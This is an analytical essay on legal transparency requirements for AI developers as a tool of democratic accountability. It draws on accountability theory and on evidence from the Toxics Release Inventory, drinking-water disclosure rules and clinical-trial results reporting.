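# Transparency requirements for AI developers as a means of democratic accountability

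## Why a democracy might require disclosure from companies and laboratories

A transparency requirement is a legal duty to give specified information to the public, a regulator or an outside examiner. Food makers must print ingredients on packets, for example, and listed companies must publish their accounts. Legislatures have begun to place similar duties on companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) to post a summary of the data used to build it. The European Union's AI Act contains a comparable rule, and Shen, Liu and colleagues liken both to nutrition labels in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). Other laws require disclosure about safety plans, accidents, and the effects of software on people who apply for jobs or benefits.

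Supporters mostly defend transparency laws as a way to hold developers to account. They therefore need to explain what accountability involves and why a private company should answer to the public at all, given that nobody elected it and its customers choose to pay it.

### How companies make and use AI models

An AI model is essentially a large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set through training. To train a language model, a computer goes through an enormous amount of text (the training data), predicts each next fragment, and adjusts the parameters slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. The developer then fine-tunes the model using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers, some from people and some from other software. The developer also adds ordinary programs around the model, such as filters that block certain requests. Frontier models are the most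 capable models of their time, and laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them.

Any of these layers can explain what a user sees. When a chatbot declines a request, the cause may be a filter, the fine-tuning or the original text. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022, revised 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI released the model in 2023 with a 100-page technical paper and a 60-page system card (also known as a transparency report), which describes the model's risks and the company's measures against them. Lazar found both documents valuable, but they also showed that the whole system was too complex for any one person to understand fully.

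The company that trains a model is its developer. An organisation that uses an AI system on people, such as an employer or a government agency, is a deployer. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models, but different organisations often fill the two roles. American courts have used a program named COMPAS to help decide which defendants to detain before trial, and Northpointe, the company that owns it, keeps the method secret. Because Northpointe knows how COMPAS calculates its scores and the courts know how judges used them, a disclosure law that binds only one of them will miss what the other knows.

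### What it takes to hold someone to account

Many people use the word "accountability" loosely. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The standard case is a minister who must appear before parliament, but the forum could also be a court, an audit office or a journalist.

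For Bovens, accountability requires that the actor could face some consequence, even if it never comes. Otherwise the actor is only providing information. The consequence does not have to be a fine, and bad publicity also counts. In many countries an ombudsman has no power to punish anyone but still counts as a forum, because parliament can take up the ombudsman's findings and press the minister.

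On this account, disclosure covers the informing step of accountability but none of the later ones. A developer might post a long safety document on its website that nobody has a duty to read. Nobody could summon the people who wrote it, and nothing would happen if a passage were wrong. Bovens says outright that transparency is not enough for accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Even the informing would be incomplete in this example, because Bovens holds that the actor owes somebody a justification as well as facts.

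In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, Jonathan Fox (2007) doubts that publishing a document reliably leads to press coverage, public anger and a change in the company's behavior. Transparency works through shame, and those who feel no shame may not mind exposure. Fox would therefore ask which kinds of transparency produce which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions, rather than whether transparency produces accountability. American factories that had to publish their toxic emissions are one place to look for an answer.

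Bovens also describes "the problem of many hands", which AI makes worse. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. An AI system involves several organisations, including data suppliers, the developer, the deployer and perhaps a contractor in between. Before a forum can demand an explanation, it has to find out who owes it one, which also requires information.

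Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, and his framework does not fully fit AI companies. In a democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to officials, and each must account to those who delegated power to them. Voters have delegated no power to a company that trains a model, so the case for making it answer to the public needs a different basis. That basis is usually the power the company holds.

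### The democratic argument

The argument has three premises. Developers have power over people who did not choose them. They also hold the information about how they use that power. Citizens and legislators cannot judge that use without the information. If all three premises are true, a democracy has a reason to compel disclosure.

Lazar, who gives the fullest defence of the claim about power, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs without their being able to do the same to you. Some of those who have it also govern, meaning they set and enforce an institution's rules. Platforms do this when they decide which posts to remove. Northpointe's chief executive could alter bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by ordering that COMPAS use one definition of fairness rather than another. Previously, an individual could do that only through legislation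 or the courts.

Lazar argues that users' agreement to a product's terms carries moral weight only where they have a reasonable alternative, and that opting out of digital life altogether is too burdensome to be one. The data one person shares also allows inferences about others who agreed to nothing. This argument seems right for a defendant, who cannot choose the software a court uses. It is weaker for someone who dislikes one chatbot and can switch to another. It is strong again for severe accidents, where the people at risk may never have used the product, although "governing" is then an odd word for what the developer does to them. Lazar grants that the case for strict standards is conditional on a system exercising governing power. Laws on frontier safety therefore rest more on the fact that a developer can expose strangers to danger.

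The easiest premise to support is that the facts are in private hands. OpenAI would not disclose GPT-4's training data or its number of parameters. Outsiders can test how a released model behaves, but Shen and colleagues point out that no amount of querying will show whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a company accurately reported its data workers' pay. A model can also memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so its output is a poor guide to its training data.

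The remaining premise is that people cannot judge what they cannot see. Lazar defends a stronger version, the publicity requirement, which holds that those who authorise power must be able to determine that its holders are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar gives the example of a town that appoints 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. If nobody can establish that this person is a constable, Lazar argues, the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

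Not everyone will accept that a right to rule depends on being able to prove it. A will can be valid although nobody alive can prove it, and perhaps a right to rule can be too. But the practical argument for disclosure does not depend on settling this question, because legislators cannot penalise a breach they have no means of detecting.

Another objection is that results matter more than explanations. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has randomised trials to show that the drug works, and doctors whose interests mostly match their patients'. Pre-trial detention has neither. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicted rearrest, nobody will learn whether the prediction was right.

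Lazar argues that developers and deployers should explain enough for a reasonably competent citizen to find out which rules a system applied, what evidence it used and who had the authority to decide. They would not have to explain the model's inner mathematics. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme sent automated debt notices to people on benefits. A class action revealed that the program averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied, and people could see the error without understanding machine learning. Where publicity would let people game a system or help an adversary, Lazar would have the explanation go to elected representatives in a secure setting, much as armed forces explain secret operations to civilian overseers.

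### Laboratories and value judgements

Much of this concerns systems already in use, but frontier developers are also research laboratories, and scientists have traditionally claimed considerable independence. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has written two books about how far that independence should go. According to Henry Richardson, Kitcher rejects both the idea that science answers only to its own standards and the idea that it answers to "vulgar democracy", meaning majority rule by untutored citizens. He proposes "well-ordered science" instead. In its first version, as Longino describes it in *Science and the Common Good*, democratic deliberation guides what scientists study and how society applies the results, but not the methods scientists use.

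The later book, *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), extends the argument to the acceptance of results. According to Matthew Brown's review, Kitcher holds that scientists who accept a claim judge it to be true enough and significant enough, and that both judgements depend on values because someone has to weigh how bad it would be to be wrong. Kitcher thinks nobody is an expert on questions of value. He therefore proposes "ideal transparency", which means that the public should be able to appreciate researchers' methods well enough to trust them. A developer that declares a model safe enough to release is making the same kind of judgement. Its engineers may know far more than anyone else about how likely a failure is, but they have no special standing on how much risk other people should bear.

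Kitcher's larger theory is harder to defend. He judges science against a conversation among all human beings, present and future, under perfect conditions, which no one can hold. Brown finds it unclear what role this leaves for actual democratic engagement, and *Kitcher on well-ordered science* argues that neither Kitcher's arguments nor the traditional ones for democracy justify the ideal. The point about safety claims does not depend on this theory, because outsiders cannot dispute the level of risk a developer considers acceptable if the developer never states it.

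### Doubts about trust and understanding

Onora O'Neill gave the BBC's Reith Lectures when British hospitals, schools and universities were filling in more and more forms for the sake of accountability. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from those lectures, O'Neill (2002) argues that transparency destroys secrecy but may do nothing about deception, which she considers the real enemy of trust. Transparency can even make deception worse, because people who know that the public will read their words may "massage the truth". They may also write something too bland to be useful. Targets distort behaviour as well. A school that has to climb a league table, for example, has a reason to pick the easier examination. An AI developer that must publish its risk assessments has similar reasons to write them defensively.

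O'Neill's evidence on trust is weaker than the rest of her case. She notes in her lectures that reports of mistrust grew in the same years as openness did. But she also argues that such reports prove little, since people who tell pollsters they mistrust the police still call them when trouble threatens. Nor should a disclosure law be judged by whether it increases trust, because people ought to trust a developer less if a report reveals that it cut corners.

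The point about deception is harder to answer, because readers who cannot check a report cannot tell whether it is true. O'Neill's remedy in the lectures is "intelligent accountability". Institutions should give an account of their successes and failures to people with the time and experience to assess it, and should provide information that others can trace to its source and test. This leaves room for disclosure laws, but checking is the most important part, and a law that only requires publication omits it.

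Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) warn that transparency can mean "seeing without knowing". According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), they argue that advocates of transparency equate seeing a system with understanding it, and assume that it will stay the same during inspection when in fact it keeps changing. Visibility can also harm the people it exposes and create false confidence in systems too complex for anyone to understand. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) adds that companies can use disclosure to shift the burden onto users, who then bear the blame for not understanding what was disclosed.

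Lazar's modest view of what needs explaining partly resolves this problem. It works for Robodebt, where the fault lay in a rule that anyone could state in a sentence. It works less well for a claim that a new model will not help someone build a weapon, because that depends on how the model would behave in untested situations. Even with the full test results, a competent citizen might be unable to tell whether the claim is true.

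Another reply is that citizens need not read the disclosures themselves. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience for the information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of the public registers in which governments list the algorithms they use, reports much the same view among scholars of public administration. Critics of those registers, including Rotterdam's court of auditors, would rather send the information to oversight bodies and watchdogs than to the general public. Relying on such intermediaries is probably the best answer to Ananny and Crawford, but it requires citizens to trust them. People disagree about whether citizens should do so when the intermediary is an evaluator who works inside the developer's offices.

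### Four questions to ask of a disclosure law

Laws that all go by the name of transparency differ enormously in what they do. Four questions bring out most of the differences.

1. What does the developer disclose? Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the distance between a law's purpose and the information it actually demands. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book learns nothing from a statement that the data include copyrighted works. She would need to be able to ask about that one title. A researcher who wants to study the data as a whole would need access to the data.

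2. To whom? A web page is open to everybody and obliges nobody to act. A confidential filing reaches a regulator who can ask questions, but voters then cannot see whether the regulator asked any. Bovens notes that charities and interest groups, which often make the keenest readers, tend to lack any power to judge or sanction.

3. Who checks it? It may be an auditor, a government inspector, a court after someone sues, or no one. For some facts, such as how a company obtained consent, Shen and colleagues expect that the push to verify may have to come from workers, suppliers or consumers who know that the published version is wrong.

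4. What follows if the information is false or missing? The law may provide for a fine or a court order, or it may leave everything to embarrassment. Shen and colleagues also describe an "impact gap", in which a developer discloses what the law requires and neither its practices nor the public's understanding changes.

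## Factory emissions and the Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people who lived nearby. In the United States, too, residents and emergency services often did not know which chemicals a local plant kept. Partly in response, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, which requires communities to plan for chemical accidents. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer 2003) explains that regulators also hoped factories would reduce their routine pollution if they had to tell the public how much they released. The Act therefore created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic chemicals that each factory releases into the air, water and land.

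The inventory does not limit releases. A plant can report releasing a million pounds of a toxic chemical and still comply with the reporting rule, which penalises only missing or inaccurate reports. Economists can therefore use the inventory to study whether publication leads to press coverage that changes conduct, as Fox doubted it would.

### What factories must report

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the inventory, requires a facility to report if it belongs to a listed industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical in a year. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the threshold for a chemical that the facility makes or processes at 75,000 pounds for 1987, 50,000 for 1988 and 25,000 from 1989. For a chemical that the facility uses in some other way, such as a cleaning solvent, the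 threshold is 10,000 pounds. These thresholds apply to the amount a facility handles, of which it may release only a small part.

The plant fills in a separate form for each chemical by 1 July of the following year. The list of chemicals grew from about 300 to more than 600 by the early 2000s. In February 2026, the EPA added another of the long-lasting industrial compounds known as PFAS, according to Water Online's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency On PFAS Pollution* (2026). More than 21,000 facilities reported for 2023, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*.

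*Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini, 2010), a critique from a free-market think tank, cites estimates that this paperwork costs up to nearly $1 billion a year. That is a lot for a programme that its supporters present as a cheap alternative to regulation, so it matters whether anyone used the data.

### Who read the figures

Few households read the raw data, which the EPA at first distributed on paper. In 1989, two non-profit groups started a computer service that gave access to the data, but Bui and Mayer think most people heard about releases from the press. They counted more than 430 reports in major newspapers between 1988 and 1995. The *Los Angeles Times* printed the worst polluters' names and addresses, the substances they released and the effects on health.

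Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested whether journalists and investors learned anything new from the first figures, which the EPA published in June 1989. Newspapers were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. On the day of publication, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value, after adjusting for the general movement of the market. Investors presumably expected clean-up costs, lawsuits or stricter rules.

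People living near the plants seem to have reacted much less. Bui and Mayer studied house prices in Massachusetts between 1987 and 1992, using indexes that track repeat sales within each ZIP code. Prices did not drop where the inventory revealed heavy pollution or recover where releases later fell, as they should have if buyers cared about the figures. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.5% in house prices from even a large fall in releases. The result held where many people read newspapers. Releases also fell no faster in communities better placed to organise against a polluter.

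Flat house prices might only mean that buyers already knew which neighbourhoods were polluted. Bui and Mayer tried to account for this by modelling buyers' expectations, which are hard to observe. According to Moulton, Sanders and Wentland, the EPA extended the inventory in 1998 to several heavily polluting industries, whose first figures came out in 2000. But Sanders found that these additional data did lead households to revise their beliefs about local pollution, so neighbours may respond when a figure surprises them.

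Still, neighbours may put less pressure on a plant than investors do. Moving away from a chemical plant is harder than buying a different food after reading a label. The plant also doesn't lose money when nearby homes lose value. Bui and Mayer point out that it may even gain, because it can buy land more cheaply if it wants to expand.

### How far releases fell

Reported releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999. The Clinton administration credited the inventory with giving companies a strong incentive to cut pollution. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports that releases fell by 54% between 1998 and 2023. A shrinking industrial base does not seem to explain the recent decline, since manufacturers' releases fell by 15% between 2014 and 2023 while their contribution to the economy grew by 13%.

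The thresholds can make these figures overstate the fall in pollution. A plant that processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical and releases 4,000 has to report the release. If it processes 24,000 pounds the next year and releases 3,900, it no longer has to report, so the inventory shows a fall of 4,000 pounds although actual pollution fell by 100. In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated from Massachusetts data that threshold effects might account for up to 40% of the reported decline there. If the same were true nationally, the 43% fall could shrink to about 26%.

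The figures also come from the companies themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with concentrations measured by EPA monitors. When companies reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. They also applied Benford's law, which holds that in many natural collections of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Where the monitors' readings follow this pattern, accurate company reports should roughly follow it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not. The test cannot distinguish careless estimates from dishonest ones, but it gives some support to O'Neill's worry that publication does little about deception. Researchers could detect the problem only because the government took its own measurements.

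Releases probably fell substantially, though by less than the headline figures suggest. It is much harder to say how much of that fall was due to disclosure. Nobody had tracked toxic releases systematically before the inventory, so there is no earlier trend for comparison, and there are no figures for plants that were exempt from reporting. Other laws were also changing at the time. Massachusetts, for example, passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989.

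### A cleaner test in drinking water

American water suppliers offer better evidence. Since the 1970s they have had to meet legal limits on contaminants and report violations to regulators. In 1996 Congress also required them to produce an annual report for customers listing any violations, and the first reports covered 1998. Regulators therefore have records of violations from before the customer reports began. The rules for distributing the reports depended on how many people a supplier served, so researchers can also compare suppliers under different rules.

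In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead summarise their 2008 study of water suppliers in Massachusetts. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail a water quality report to every household, while smaller ones only had to make it available. Before 1998, the large suppliers broke a rule about once every two years. Having to mail the reports cut their violations by 30–44%, and their more serious health violations by 40–57%.

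The two economists then joined Jonathan Baker in a national study of 46,900 water systems between 1990 and 2001, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023). They matched systems serving more than 500 people, which had to publish their reports, with similar systems below that size, which only had to supply them on request, and compared how violations changed in each group after 1998. Publication reduced health-based violations by 0.039 per system per year, from an average of 0.119, or by about a third. The effect lasted for the four years they could observe. They found no effect when they tested false start dates of 1994, 1995, 1996 and 1997, which suggests that violations in the two groups were not already diverging before the rule.

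This evidence is much stronger than any available for factories, but it has weaknesses. The result disappeared in one version of the analysis that left out systems serving more than 10,000 people, so the larger systems may account for most of it. States also reported only about three quarters of health-based violations to the EPA. Finally, the suppliers already had to obey binding limits, so the study shows that publicity can improve compliance with a rule but doesn't test whether publicity can replace one.

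The reason the suppliers improved is less clear. Most are local monopolies, so customers could not easily switch. In earlier work, Bennear and Olmstead favoured a political explanation, that suppliers improved because they faced or feared public complaints. They came to doubt this when the national study found that the effect did not vary consistently with customers' income, race, education or politics. Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that operators learned from compiling the reports and improved their processes.

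This does not quite rule out public pressure. A manager who dreads having to admit a violation to customers may fix the plant before anyone complains, and would do so in both rich and poor counties. The suppliers had also been reporting violations to regulators for years, so the change in 1998 was that the public could see this information.

### The action cycle and its critics

The usual theory of how disclosure works comes from Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who call it the "action cycle" in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). People must notice and understand the new information, then act on it, for example by selling shares or buying a different product. The company must then notice their response and find it worthwhile to change its conduct. If any step fails, the disclosure achieves nothing. In *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of the book, they ask for information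 about specific products and practices in standardised formats, so that people can compare it.

The theory fits the factory evidence reasonably well. Investors could act on the figures within hours, and companies watch their share prices. Householders had few ways to act that plant managers would notice. The theory fits the drinking water evidence less well. According to Baker and colleagues, Fung, Graham and Weil expected the effect of the water reports to fade, because suppliers gained little from disclosure and no citizens' groups were pressing them, but the effect did not fade in the years the study covered. The action cycle is probably one of several ways in which disclosure can work, and companies may sometimes respond because they expect people to read the figures, rather than because of anything readers do.

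Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure mostly does not work. They blame the politics that produce disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that must comply, and above all the limits on what people can do with the information. Their typical cases are loan documents, medical consent forms and terms of service, which hardly anyone reads and even fewer understand. Legislators like disclosure laws because these laws seem to solve a problem without spending public money or banning anything. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) concludes that disclosure has failed "in method after method, in decade after decade" and cannot be fixed.

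The house-price study supports part of this argument, and Bui and Mayer doubt that the public can process complex information about hazardous emissions. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge disclosure by whether it improves the decisions of the person who receives it, and the inventory does not depend on that. A resident of a factory town could benefit without seeing the figures, provided that a journalist, a fund manager or a campaigner saw them. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects more broadly that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. The inventory is a good example of how disclosed information can reach readers, but it is less certain that those readers caused pollution to fall, and a sceptic can fairly ask for better evidence of that than the reported totals.

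Expert readers can also defend a disclosure law. In December 2006 the EPA allowed more plants to file a short certificate instead of the detailed form. The Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation, calculated in *Stolen Inventory* that industry in California could then handle almost 600,000 pounds of toxic chemicals a year without telling the public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, warned in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) that many communities could lose information. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

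### What made the inventory usable, and what AI has

Outsiders can use the inventory because every plant reports each year on the same form and in the same unit. A reporter with no training in chemistry can rank the factories in a county and see which have improved.

The inventory reports releases in pounds (grams for dioxins, which are dangerous in tiny amounts), but weight is a poor measure of harm. A pound of mercury is far more harmful than a pound of acetone, and someone has to convert the quantities into health risks before a family can know its risk of cancer. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, describes how Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists mapped plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a potent carcinogen. More than 14 million people lived within five miles of a facility that emitted it. Minovi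 could single out 23 sterilisation plants because the EPA had estimated the cancer risk they posed, and campaigners used the map to press for tighter limits. In 2026 the EPA left such estimates out of its national air pollution data, which is separate from the inventory, but still released the raw pollution figures.

AI developers do not have even an imperfect unit of harm. Training computation is a common measure, but it resembles the 25,000-pound threshold more than the figure for releases, because it measures how much went into a model and indicates very little about the harm the model might do. Two developers may both state that a model passed its tests for help with weapons when they used different tests and pass marks. Counts of accidents could come closer to a unit of harm if every developer counted the same things.

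Regular reporting would be easier to arrange, because developers already publish transparency reports with major models, often more than once a year. Comparing those reports over time would be difficult. Lead is the same substance every year, but a new model may have abilities that last year's tests did not cover. Developers would have to repeat some old tests alongside the new ones to reveal a trend.

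Comparing companies is harder still. Economists could look for patterns and catch implausible numbers because they had data from tens of thousands of plants. There are only a handful of frontier developers, too few for most of the statistical methods researchers used on factories and water suppliers. But a few specialist journalists and campaigners could read everything these developers publish.

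They would also need a way to check it, as the government's air monitors allowed for factories. Outside tests of released models partly serve this purpose, but researchers cannot run them on a model that a developer uses only internally.

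## Clinical trials and the duty to publish results

A clinical trial tests a treatment on human volunteers, usually by comparing those who receive it with others who do not. The sponsor, the company or institution that runs the trial, learns the result first, and for a long time it could decide whether anyone else did. A company with two successful trials and three failures could send the successes to medical journals and leave the failures unpublished. A doctor who read every published study would then conclude that the drug worked.

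The best-known example is paroxetine, an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Paxil. American doctors wrote nearly 900,000 prescriptions for it for children and adolescents in 2002, according to PsychiatryOnline. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK, accusing it of concealing negative findings about the drug's safety and effectiveness in young people. He alleged that the company had run five trials in this age group and published data from only one. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) states that the suppressed results showed an increase in suicidal thoughts among children.

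In GSK's partial defence, Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) reports that the company had given the results of all its paediatric trials to the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and had presented the available negative results at medical conventions. If so, the regulator had the evidence, but family doctors prescribing the drug probably did not. GSK settled within three months. It paid $2.5 million and, as CMAJ reported, agreed to run a public online registry of its trials for ten years. British prosecutors also investigated GSK over delays in telling the British regulator about safety problems. Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research* notes that they brought no charges because the law at the time was too weak.

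### From a journal rule to a federal law

The New York settlement bound only GSK. Congress had created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, under a 1997 law that required sponsors to register trials for serious diseases, but Sim and Detmer found that compliance with registration laws was incomplete. Medical journals had more leverage because researchers need publications. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains that from 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration before enrolling participants a condition of publication in its member journals. But this did little to deter a company that never meant to publish, and it did not require anyone to report results.

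Section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 added a duty to publish results. The Act did not make clear which trials it covered, and the government did not settle the question until 2016, when it issued a "Final Rule" that took effect in January 2017. The rule covers most trials that have some link to the United States and test drugs, vaccines or medical devices regulated by the FDA. It excludes feasibility studies of devices and phase 1 trials, which are small, early studies that mainly look at safety.

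Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They state its purpose, design, locations, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked, such as the number of deaths within a year. Sponsors must submit tables of results, including side effects, within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers last measure the primary outcome.

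A sponsor that misses the deadline first receives a warning called a pre-notice. If it still does not comply, the FDA can issue a public notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the violation. After that, the FDA can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation. Agencies can also withhold federal grants, as McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* notes. Knowingly submitting false information is a separate violation.

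### Compliance without fines

The first trials under the Final Rule came due in January 2018. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole registry and identified the trials that should have reported by September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time. Including late reports, the figure was 63.8%. Many sponsors missed the one-year deadline only narrowly, since the median trial took 424 days to report, but 1,523 trials had no results.

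After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities. Trials that the US government sponsored did worst, with 31.4% reported on time.

Compliance seems to have improved since, although the exact rate is unknown. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results on the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. Both are lower than the 2019 figure of 36%. But a growing share of the trials are several years past their deadline, so sponsors have had longer to catch up, and the share without results would fall even if sponsors were no more punctual than before. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug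 Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that results took more than a year to appear on average. Some of that delay may be lawful, because sponsors can apply for extra time while a product awaits approval.

The FDA has hardly used its powers. It sent 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In mid-2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight public notices and no fines. In October the agency sent two more notices, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*). DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

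The FDA said in 2018 that it preferred "voluntary compliance" and would concentrate on riskier trials and repeat offenders. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices of noncompliance but would not commit to fining anyone, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames the way the law was drafted, saying that FDA staff have to search each trial's files to find out whether the law applies.

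On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed not to have reported results. TranspariMED had proposed this approach and expects it to get hundreds of results reported. Christopher Morten, who led the petition, feared the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", and the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch wanted the agency to impose fines.

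It is hard to say whether sponsors face the possible consequences that Bovens requires for accountability. A sponsor that has watched the FDA for eight years has little reason to fear a fine, but it may have more reason to fear lawsuits. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns clients in *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial Results* that patients who sue over a drug's side effects could cite a missed deadline as evidence of concealment, whether or not the FDA penalised it.

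### Naming the sponsors that miss a deadline

Outsiders can calculate compliance rates because, once a trial is registered with a completion date, anyone can work out when its results are due and check whether they have appeared. If a trial is neither registered nor published, the register gives no sign that results are missing. The law also requires sponsors to keep their entries accurate, so a sponsor whose trial looks overdue only because its entry is out of date is still in breach.

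The Bennett Institute at Oxford University built a public website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, on the grounds that the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance itself. The site names each overdue trial and its sponsor, counts the days since the deadline, and ranks sponsors by their record. Goldacre, who helped build it, had argued for public audit and individual accountability in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015).

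Naming sponsors did not quickly improve reporting. DeVito and colleagues launched the tracker in 2018, but the share of trials reported on time stayed flat from that July until their study ended in September 2019. There is better evidence that such figures can influence a regulator. In May 2026 TranspariMED publicised an academic study which found that half of European drug trials were violating the EU's newer reporting law. Twenty health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency in June, and the agency announced reforms in July. According to *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026), the agency now publishes the proportion of due trials with missing results, which is under 10%, and helps national regulators identify those trials.

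The gap between "half" and "under 10%" may partly reflect different measures, since a late or incomplete report can break the law without counting as missing. Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, adds that regulators do not appear to check whether the uploaded documents contain everything the law requires, and earlier research found that some lacked basic outcome data. Missing reports are much easier to spot in a public register than poor ones.

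The campaigners, much like the ombudsman in Bovens's account, had no power over sponsors, but they could embarrass a body that did. They also needed a list of the sponsors that had to report results. If a disclosure law creates no such list, outsiders cannot tell whether a company ignored the law or was not covered by it. New York City's law on hiring software has this problem, and hardly any employers published an audit under it.

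### Declaring the outcome in advance

Registration also addresses a subtler form of selective reporting. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten outcomes, such as blood pressure, strokes and days in hospital. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who can choose their primary outcome after seeing the data can report that one as a success without falsifying any data. If they have to register the primary outcome beforehand, readers can see whether they changed it.

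Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

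Registration may not have caused this drop. Every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Baker and colleagues could compare large water suppliers with small ones that faced a weaker rule, but Kaplan and Irvin had no unregistered trials from the later period. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, so they could rule out the explanation that newer trials compared drugs with effective rivals instead. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials, and journals had tightened their reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin state that their study does not allow conclusions about cause.

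The dates in their data raise another doubt. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, some as early as 1991, so investigators must have registered many of them partway through. Registering late could still stop investigators from choosing an outcome after seeing the final results, but it is a weaker commitment than registering before enrolment.

Another of their findings is more persuasive. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in almost half of the trials. This shows how much room earlier investigators would have had to switch outcomes, though it does not prove that they did.

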